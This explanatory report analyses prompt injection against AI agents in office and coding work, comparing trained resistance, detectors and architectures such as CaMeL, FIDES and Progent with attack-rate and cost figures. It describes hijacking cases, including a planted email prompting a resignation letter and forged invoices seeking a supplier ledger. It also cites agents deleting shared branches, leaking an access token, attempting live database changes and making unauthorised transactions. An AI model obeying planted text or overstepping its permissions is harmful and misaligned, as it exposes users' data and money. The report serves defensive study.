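The $2.5 billion figure is the latest available for Claude Code alone. It is now badly out of date, since Anthropic's total run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A PitchBook analyst quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown* called Claude Code the "biggest catalyst" of Anthropic's growth.

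Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing has more recent figures on spending per user. In the third quarter of 2026, business users on its Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of those who did spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. That would be at most about $1,500 a month. The gap between typical users in the two groups must be smaller, because these figures compare the heaviest Claude Code users with the average non-user.

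When companies object to these agents in public, they often object to the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports an AI consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, though the account is second-hand and covers all uses of Claude, not just coding. Uber's chief operating officer said it was hard to connect the share of code written with Claude Code to more useful features for customers. Willison (2026) complained in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that headlines had exaggerated this remark, but it concerned value, not safety. The return on spending may be what limits these companies' use of agents.

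### Why programmers accept the risk

One explanation is that programmers can undo most of what the agent does, because version control records every change to their code and lets them restore an earlier state. But it can't reverse everything. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared code branches, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter a live database. Version control might recover the branches, but it couldn't undo the token's exposure.

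Programmers can also test the agent's output. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to check because people can run it, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Tests catch a program that gives wrong answers, but they may miss one that gives correct answers and also sends a copy of the data elsewhere.

A third explanation is that the person who uses the agent often chooses it. The article in 华尔街见闻 interprets Anthropic's free access as a way to get developers to use Claude and later push their employers to buy it. A programmer who turns off the prompts saves time immediately, while the employer bears most of the harm from a leak. This can't be the whole explanation, because more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and organisations that spend that much have presumably involved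 someone besides the programmers.

The table applies these explanations to other kinds of work. The entries are judgements about typical arrangements, not measurements.

| Work | Can staff undo the agent's actions? | Can a cheap check catch errors? | Who chooses the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly | Often, by running tests | Often the programmer |
| Accounts payable | Ledger entries, but often not payments | Partly, by matching invoices to orders | Finance director, perhaps with auditors |
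| Legal work | Drafts, but not documents already filed or sent | Rarely, since a lawyer must read them | Law firm or legal department |
| Customer service | Some refunds, but not messages | Rarely before a customer complains | Head of the department |

The explanations fit legal work worst. An agent that drafts a contract can do little harm until somebody sends it, but a lawyer may need nearly as long to check the contract as to write it. A better defence against manipulation would not shorten that check. Customer service has a similar problem at a larger scale, because the main appeal of agents there is that they can answer people without an employee reading each reply.

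Office agents have nevertheless found users. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other applications, in January 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same age, though Cowork launched to a much larger customer base. People who don't code spend little on average, which suggests that most use Cowork lightly. Their employers may limit its permissions, or their tasks may need less computing, but the filing's averages can't separate these explanations.

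Companies tolerate a coding agent's mistakes because programmers can undo its changes and test its results. That does not explain why they tolerate the risk of theft, since stolen source code is as hard to recover as a stolen ledger. They seem either to think theft unlikely or to consider the work worth the risk. A finance director could reach the same conclusion about the invoice agent, but she would first have to deal with its mistakes. She could hold its payments for a day and use ordinary software to match each one to a purchase order. This would give the accounts department some of the ability programmers have to check and reverse an agent's work, but it would not stop the agent from emailing the ledger to a stranger.

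## Defences that make the model harder to fool

One way to protect the invoice agent from a forged invoice is to make its model less likely to obey the invoice's text. Developers train models to give outsiders' text less authority, mark that text so the model can recognise it, and screen it with separate detectors. To satisfy the fourth premise, such a defence must work against attackers who adapt to it, and buyers must be able to see that it does.

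### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's standing instructions outrank the user's request and both outrank anything the agent reads through a tool. During training, the model is given conflicting instructions and scores better for following the higher-ranking one. The invoice agent would learn to treat a demand for the ledger as part of the invoice's text rather than as an instruction, though, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued, such training can't guarantee this.

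OpenAI also trains its agents on attacks that another model invents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. An attacker model proposes a piece of planted text, and a simulator shows how the agent would react. The attacker model can revise and retest the text several times before it settles on an attack. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that succeeded. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

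This training probably protects best against attacks that resemble the ones it used. OpenAI's attacker model found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. It can also read the agent's hidden reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over criminals, but OpenAI still has to find each new type of attack before they do.

Resistance to indirect injection has improved quickly in OpenAI's own tests. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18. However, the tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra's score may partly reflect practice against the same attacker.

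### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The software around the model marks all passages that came from outside, and the model's standing instructions are not to follow orders in them. A simpler method is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are cheap, and a company can add them to a model it did not train.

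Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that the model can still obey a marked passage if it sounds as if the user wrote it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents doing simulated work such as banking, travel booking and office messaging, and found spotlighting among the less effective.

### Detectors that screen what the agent reads

A detector scans incoming text before the agent acts on it and removes or flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. A company can update the detector without retraining the agent's model because the two are separate. A detector can miss hostile text, as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak, or remove harmless text that the agent needs.

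Ma and colleagues measured how much hostile text gets past detectors. They tested each detector against the fixed attacks in an existing benchmark, then against an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve its text and learned only whether its attempts had worked. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

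| Detector | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4 percent of the time with no defence, so PIGuard still cut that rate by almost half. But a buyer who had seen only PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attacks would have expected much better protection.

Detectors did worst when the user let a document determine what the agent should do. PIGuard let through 17.3 percent of adaptive attacks when the user had specified the whole task, such as changing an address to a given one. That rose to 54.2 percent when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. Detectors look for text that resembles an order, and every item on a to-do list is an order. Most of the invoice agent's work falls between these two cases.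 When the user says "Pay the bill in this file", for example, the file supplies the amount and the payee. OpenAI likewise advises Atlas users to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

Absolute attack success rates would probably be lower for current models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attacker beat PIGuard only 4.6 percent of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with no defence, so almost any detector tested on it would have looked excellent.

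Ma and colleagues also cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues found that strong enough attackers could push success rates against many published defences back above 90 percent. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 used automated search to improve the attack, but researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten attacks.

### What the defences cost in useful work

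On every model Ma and colleagues tested, the detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, even when nobody was attacking. The detectors removed harmless content along with the planted instructions. A company that installed either one could therefore lose much of the labour savings it expected from the agent.

A trained model can lose content in the same way. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests give the same score to a model that ignores a planted instruction and to one that correctly handles it as text. They built 1,168 tasks in which these behaviours lead to different answers. In one, the model must list every university in a document, and the planted text is a question about Stanford. A model that answers the question has obeyed the planted text. One that adds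 Stanford to its list has correctly treated the question as part of the document. One that leaves Stanford out has ignored the planted text, so its list is incomplete.

Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore that text. None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences they tested scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, reached 96.5 percent fidelity but only 47.8 percent security. SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to disregard instructions in its data, raised Llama's security to 99.3 percent but lowered its fidelity to 71.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2 percent security and 67.7 percent fidelity. Letting models reason at length raised security by 12.6 points on average and left fidelity almost unchanged, so gains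 in security don't always bring equal losses in fidelity. The study used fixed attacks and models older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better on both measures.

Invoices contain many legitimate instructions, such as a request to quote a new order number. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is hostile, and SecAlign makes Llama ignore harmless instructions as often as it ignored the planted ones. For every 10,000 instructions, SecAlign would prevent about half a hijacking and cause about 2,550 extra omissions, or roughly 5,000 omissions per hijacking prevented. If each omission cost $5 of a clerk's time, the defence would pay for itself only if a hijacking cost more than about $25,000. A stolen ledger might cost that much, but a false entry that staff could correct would not. Hermon and colleagues conclude that no single setting suits every use, because the best choice depends on the relative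 cost of a hijacking and a lost passage.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Gray Swan, a security company, holds public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and builds a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. The attackers try to steal or destroy data, take over systems or make unauthorised payments. The paper on the competition, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, so the benchmark is more a shared test than an independent one, although Gray Swan runs it rather than the developers.

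The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The figures come from OpenAI's card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Both cards appeared in September 2026 and report tests that used about 1,800 attacks from that year's competitions.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
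| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

Most models from other developers in Anthropic's comparison had attack success rates between 24 and 53 percent within 15 attempts. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's extra protections against injection, while Astra ran with its safeguards on, so extra protection does not explain Claude's lead.

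Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers tailor their text to the target models, which then score worse. The 1.0 percent rate for Fable 5.1 therefore measures its resistance to attacks developed against other models, but a criminal who wanted to hijack an agent built on Fable 5.1 could tailor attacks to that model.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the agent does. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 percent when it wrote code and 0.0 percent when it called tools directly. The invoice agent would be calling tools directly if it used the company's mail and ledger software through direct connections, and operating a computer through the screen if it clicked through suppliers' websites.

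Anthropic also tested its models against an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which got 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios, but against earlier Claude models. The table shows the results for models using extended reasoning, with and without Anthropic's probes for injected instructions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes on |
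|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but the attacker still broke 18 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the best score on the benchmark of known attacks but did much worse in this test than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the three to hijack, although it had done worse than Opus 5 on the benchmark in July. Attacks on the benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9 percent of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A buyer can't assume that the model with the best score on one test will be the safest for another job.

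Anthropic calls the coding test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact setup they face or get 200 tries at it. Opus 5 did better in browsers, resisting every attack in 129 scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, about 2 percent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Much of the protection in browsers comes from outside the model. Browser attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

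These figures also go out of date quickly. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0 percent in July to 4.8 percent in September, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 20.0 to 27.0 percent. The September version of the benchmark in Anthropic's card had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the rise probably reflects a harder test rather than weaker models. Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled the reasoning settings in some earlier coding results. Buyers can compare models more easily now that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on the same outside benchmark, but buyers would need to check again after every new model and set of attacks.

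Few buyers could run such tests themselves. OpenAI can inspect its own models and attack them continuously, while most of its customers can only observe how the models behave. In VentureBeat's survey of 100 technical decision-makers, 34.7 percent said their organisation had bought and installed dedicated tools for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. The others had not or could not confirm it, so many of them probably rely on whatever protection their model's developer provides.

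### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 percent success rate, 100 attempts give the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Attempts | At a 1% success rate | At a 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
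| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

If a defence cuts the success rate to a tenth, the attacker has to send about ten times as many messages to get the same result, which is easy by email. The messages can also go to different companies. Anthropic notes that an attacker could send one email to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1 percent success rate, an average of one of the thousand agents would follow the instruction, and the attacker may not care whose it is.

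The formula can greatly overstate the danger to a single company, though, because attempts are not really independent. Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would give 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. For Fable 5.1 with probes, a 2.05 percent success rate would imply at least one success in 39 of the 40 coding scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18. Successes are concentrated in the scenarios where the agent is weak, and the manufacturer cannot tell from an average rate whether its invoice agent is one of the weak ones.

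Repeated attempts also give the target more chances to notice the attack. If the manufacturer's mail system blocked a sender after ten suspicious invoices, an attacker with a 1 percent success rate per invoice would have less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding from that address. Using many addresses could get around the block, but would take more effort.

### Expected loss on two tasks

Whether a success rate is low enough depends on what the agent saves and what a successful attack costs. Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer receives 100 forged invoices a year, each with the same chance of fooling the invoice agent. If the agent only records invoices in the ledger, staff can find and correct a false entry before anybody pays it. Changing a supplier's bank details without approval is harder to reverse, because a thief is unlikely to return the next payment.

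| | Record invoices | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' time saved each year | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of one successful attack | $500 | $150,000 |
| Expected yearly loss at a 1% success rate | $500 | $150,000 |
| Expected yearly loss at a 0.1% success rate | $50 | $15,000 |
| Success rate at which loss equals saving | 80% | 0.02% |

With these figures, the company should let the agent record invoices even if the model is easy to fool, and should not let it change bank details on its own even if the model is ten times as hard to fool as it is now. A better model would change the decision only for tasks in between. If writing to suppliers about errors saved $20,000 a year and a leaked ledger cost $100,000, the expected loss would be $100,000 at a 1 percent success rate but $10,000 at 0.1 percent, which would make the permission worth granting.

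The number of forged invoices is the least certain figure. Criminals would probably send more of them to companies whose agents could move money, which would raise the expected loss from granting that permission. An average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be, and a small company might refuse a risk that a large one could absorb. Syed and colleagues class managing financial accounts as high-risk but recoverable, though payments, unlike ledger entries, often can't be reversed.

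Mistakes would add to these losses. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions that made mistakes likely. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 percent of these tests, and in 4.3 percent with a policy telling it when to ask for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 38.0 percent without the policy and 7.4 percent with it. Ordinary work would probably produce fewer errors.

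### Living with phishing and fraud

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". Models have since become much harder to hijack, but none of the new results contradicts OpenAI's statement. Companies that refuse every permission until injection is impossible might wait forever.

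Companies do not apply that standard to people. Employees fall for phishing emails and false invoices, yet companies still give them email accounts and access to the ledger, much as shops accept payment cards despite fraud. OpenAI's stated goal is that users should be able to trust an agent as they would a capable and security-conscious colleague, who can also be deceived. The table above is unfair to the agent because it counts every loss against it, though a clerk would also have accepted some of the forgeries. If a clerk working alone accepted one forged request in 100, an agent fooled at the same rate would add no losses, and the $3,000 saving would be a gain.

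Thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, so text that deceives one agent may deceive many others before anybody notices, whereas an email that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next. But the developer can repair the model for all its customers at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot after EchoLeak, while each company has to train its own clerks.

Companies also rarely rely on a clerk's judgement alone to approve a change of bank details. They may phone the supplier on a number they already have, which would expose a forgery that had fooled either a clerk or an agent.

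## Defences that limit what a fooled agent can do

Checking a payment request by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has works even when a forged request has fooled the person who read it. Several research groups have built the same kind of protection into the software around an agent. They assume that outside text will sometimes mislead the model, so they let ordinary code decide which actions go ahead. Attackers can't get past such a check by rewording or repeating an attack, though persistence does work against detectors and models trained to resist injection. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do.

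### How CaMeL works

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One takes the user's request and controls the tools but never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can get it to return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the right steps but sends the document to the attacker.

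DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this hole by tracking where each piece of data came from. With CaMeL in place, the accounts-payable agent would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. For each new invoice, the program extracts the supplier's number, the order number and the amount, and looks up that supplier in the ledger. If the details don't match, it writes to the supplier at the address in the ledger. Otherwise it adds the bill to the list for the finance team.
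2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs something from an invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which must answer in a fixed form such as a number or a date.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags, so a total that includes a figure from an invoice also counts as untrusted.
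5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy that the company has set for that tool. The policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. The company can have the interpreter ask a person about calls that the policy does not allow.

### The forged invoice under CaMeL

Under CaMeL, the attempt to steal the supplier ledger fails because the planning model never receives the forged invoice's instruction, and the program it wrote has no line that reads the whole ledger. The reading model receives the instruction but has no tool to carry it out.

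CaMeL also stops an attack in which the agent does what the clerk asked. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to send queries to whatever address is on the invoice. An attacker could send an invoice with a deliberate error and his own address, hoping that the agent's query will quote details from the ledger. The interpreter would have tagged the address as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the email or refer it to the clerk. Emails to addresses in the ledger would still go out, so the manufacturer doesn't have to ban outgoing email.

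False information is harder to stop. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that planted text can still change a value that the reading model returns. Even without planted text, a dishonest supplier can bill $9,400 for a delivery that should have cost $4,900, and the reading model will copy the figure correctly. The interpreter will tag the figure as untrusted, but it tags every invoice amount that way because suppliers write the invoices.

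One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. This policy would block the false bill, but also every genuine one. The manufacturer needs a trusted figure to compare with the invoice, such as the price on its own purchase order. If it ordered a repair without agreeing a price, it has no such figure, and somebody has to judge whether the bill is reasonable.

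Another remaining danger is that an attacker's text can mislead employees. If the program copies suppliers' remarks into the list for the finance team, a forged invoice can include a remark that the supplier has changed banks. The agent has done nothing forbidden, but an employee who believes the remark may send the next payment to a thief.

The protection also depends on the policies. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) found that practical attacks still worked against every agent design tested, including the paper's own, when the policy checks were switched off. DeepMind's researchers concede that users have to write and update the policies, and that approval fatigue remains a problem.

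### FIDES and the Rule of Two

CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program before the agent reads anything, whereas FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It hides untrusted results from the planning model by storing them in variables, named containers that the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

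The planning model may open a variable if it needs to, but everything it does afterwards is treated as influenced by untrusted text. The policy then refuses important actions or asks a person to approve them. The agent may still send data to people who are entitled to read it. For example, suppose the accounts staff may read the ledger entries of suppliers A and B, but each supplier may read only its own. Only the accounts staff may read a message that combines the two entries, so a fooled agent could not email it to either supplier.

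FIDES comes close to automatically enforcing Meta's Rule of Two, which lets an unsupervised agent have only two of the three risky properties. An agent running on FIDES can start with access to the ledger and the ability to send email, but it loses most of its ability to send email when it reads a stranger's text.

The manufacturer could also follow the Rule of Two without such software by splitting the work into sessions. One session would read invoices but have no email tool, and another would write to suppliers without seeing any invoices. The split protects the ledger only if the sessions exchange nothing but fixed fields, such as an invoice number and a code for the type of error. If the first session passed on a written summary, the summary could contain the attacker's instruction.

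### Progent, DRIFT and Lockdown Mode

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules, without changing the agent. The rules specify which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For instance, after the invoice agent looks up a supplier, a new rule could limit its emails to that supplier's address.

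A fooled model might propose a rule that helps the attacker, so Progent uses separate software to work out whether a proposal would narrow or widen what the agent may do. Narrower rules take effect immediately, while wider ones need approval, either from a person or through a setting the company has chosen. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of the updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks tool calls but not the text the agent writes, and that people who write its rules by hand easily make mistakes.

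*DRIFT* (2025) describes a similar system in which a model lists the expected tool calls in order, with a checklist of their details. If the agent departs from this plan, another model decides whether the departure is acceptable. A third component removes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Because the agent can depart from the plan, it can adapt more easily than under CaMeL, but an attacker who fools the model that judges departures can get past the defence.

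OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for users at high risk of attack, restricts features that could leak data. For example, it limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no request to an attacker's website leaves OpenAI's systems. The setting needs no plan or rules for each task. But it doesn't stop planted text from distorting an answer, and with it on, the invoice agent could not look up current information on a supplier's website.

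All these defences give up some flexibility for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who say their recommended designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### The cost on AgentDojo

Most of these groups use AgentDojo to measure how much their defences hinder the agent's work. This benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. The tests pair these tasks with planted instructions and record the attack success rate and the utility, which is the share of tasks the agent completes. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and Shi and colleagues say it did not reduce the agent's utility.

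*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares several defences on the same 15 models and finds much larger losses. Anyone can download these models, and 13 are small enough to run on modest hardware. The table gives averages, including tokens used, which vendors usually charge for.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
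| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |

CaMeL was by far the most secure of the three, with 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts, 17 of them on a single model. But agents using it completed fewer than half as many tasks as agents with no defence, and used over three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that filter text or add instructions.

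These utility figures are probably too pessimistic for a company that uses a leading commercial model. CaMeL needs its planning model to write a working program, and one of the small models failed to do so in 68 percent of cases. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the utility loss in earlier AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30 percent.

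Xu and colleagues also found that when a model writes a faulty program for CaMeL, the task usually fails but the company's data stays safe, whereas a faulty rule for Progent may let an attack through. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models under Progent, and the rules also blocked 25 to 77 percent of the changes agents tried to make while under attack. Better models did not solve this. In one model family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0 percent for the smallest model to 14.2 percent for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily.

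### Counting approvals as a cost

Kolluri and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences because it sets a defended agent that must work alone against an undefended one that can do anything without asking. Companies rarely give an undefended agent that freedom. In a popular code editor, for example, GitHub Copilot Chat looks things up freely but asks the user to approve its other tool calls. A fairer comparison would count how many tasks each agent can finish safely with a given number of approvals.

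On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, FIDES completed 50.1 percent of tasks without any approval, against 24.3 percent for an undefended agent that had to ask before every important action. Over all the tasks each completed, FIDES needed about 19 approvals and the undefended agent about 48. The defence therefore let the agent do more on its own, a benefit that attack success rate alone would not show. A clerk is also more likely to read the requests when there are 19 than when there are 48.

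This matters for the fifth premise, that companies would lift their limits if they had a credible defence. With this kind of defence, a company that requires approvals only because it fears manipulation could safely drop many of them. But Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that it can't replace approvals meant to catch the model's own mistakes or satisfy regulators. They also assume that people will reject every malicious action they are asked to approve, which is optimistic because users readily accept approval requests.

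### Why fixed plans fail on open-ended work

In a typical AgentDojo task, the agent must pay the bill in a certain file. The planning model can tell from the request alone that the agent needs to read the file and then send the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. An agent that sticks to its original plan therefore does well on AgentDojo, even if it would fail as soon as something unexpected happened.

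AgentDyn, a benchmark published in February 2026, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to revise its plan as it works. While an agent is buying something, for example, the shop may ask for a one-time code that it has just emailed to the customer. Or the agent may try to upload a change to a shared code project and receive a message that it must first download somebody else's changes. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table shows results for three commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

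| Defence | Completed, GPT-4o | Completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Completed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 11.9–37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8–3.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 0–1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL let no attack through but completed no tasks, the same result as an agent that does nothing. Progent lost about half to seven-eighths of the tasks that undefended agents completed, and DRIFT lost about 30 to 45 percent.

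CaMeL fails here because it guarantees that text from outside can't add a step to its program. The shop's request for a code comes from outside and would add a step, opening the mailbox. An attacker's instruction to email the ledger also comes from outside and would also add a step. CaMeL can't allow the shop's request without some way to tell it apart from the attacker's, and researchers built the defence because the two are hard to tell apart.

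Costa and colleagues define the distinction formally. Let D be all the possible contents of the data that an agent might find, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the contents are d. The task is "data independent" if some sequence works in every case:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A planner that never reads the data can reliably complete only data-independent tasks, whose steps are the same whatever the data contains. Upvoting a particular post is data independent, but doing everything on a to-do list is not, because the list determines the steps.

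A planning model could try to anticipate surprises by writing branches into its program, such as "if the shop asks for a code, open the mailbox". But the model can't foresee everything, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker may then be able to influence which branch the program takes. The paper concludes that agents in changing environments need to revise their plans and policies as they work, and that the main difficulty is doing this securely.

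Progent revises its rules, but errors accumulate over a long task. If, for example, the rules allowed the right action at each step 90 percent of the time, independently, an agent would complete a three-step task 73 percent of the time (0.9³) and a seven-step task 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). Li and colleagues found that Progent also struggled to choose permissions when there were more tools, and eventually blocked almost everything useful.

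AgentDyn probably overstates what a company would lose. It includes only tasks that defeat fixed plans, and its agents had to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. If a clerk could approve extra steps, many of the failed tasks might succeed. Shi and colleagues have also revised Progent since the version that Li and colleagues cite. Neither benchmark uses a sample of real company work, so the share of tasks that need replanning, about 6 percent in one and 100 percent in the other, is weak evidence of how much of an accounts department's work needs it.

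Newer models also weaken the case for accepting such a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72 percent of AgentDyn's tasks with no added defence, and attacks tailored to the scenarios succeeded only 3.0 percent of the time. Li and colleagues concede that these attacks were weak by the standard of the newest models. Still, a company would prefer an agent that completes no tasks only if it greatly feared a rare successful attack.

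### Attempts to narrow the gap

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planning model the security rules so that it can avoid breaking them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. A list of ten jobs emailed by a trusted colleague then needs one approval instead of ten. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, nine percentage points more than FIDES. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 against 75.7 percent) but needed about half as many approvals.

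A single approval for a whole document makes security depend more on the person who gives it. Someone who approves a to-do list must notice if an attacker added one of the ten jobs, or if the file contains hidden text. Approving each action would give that person another chance to spot the problem.

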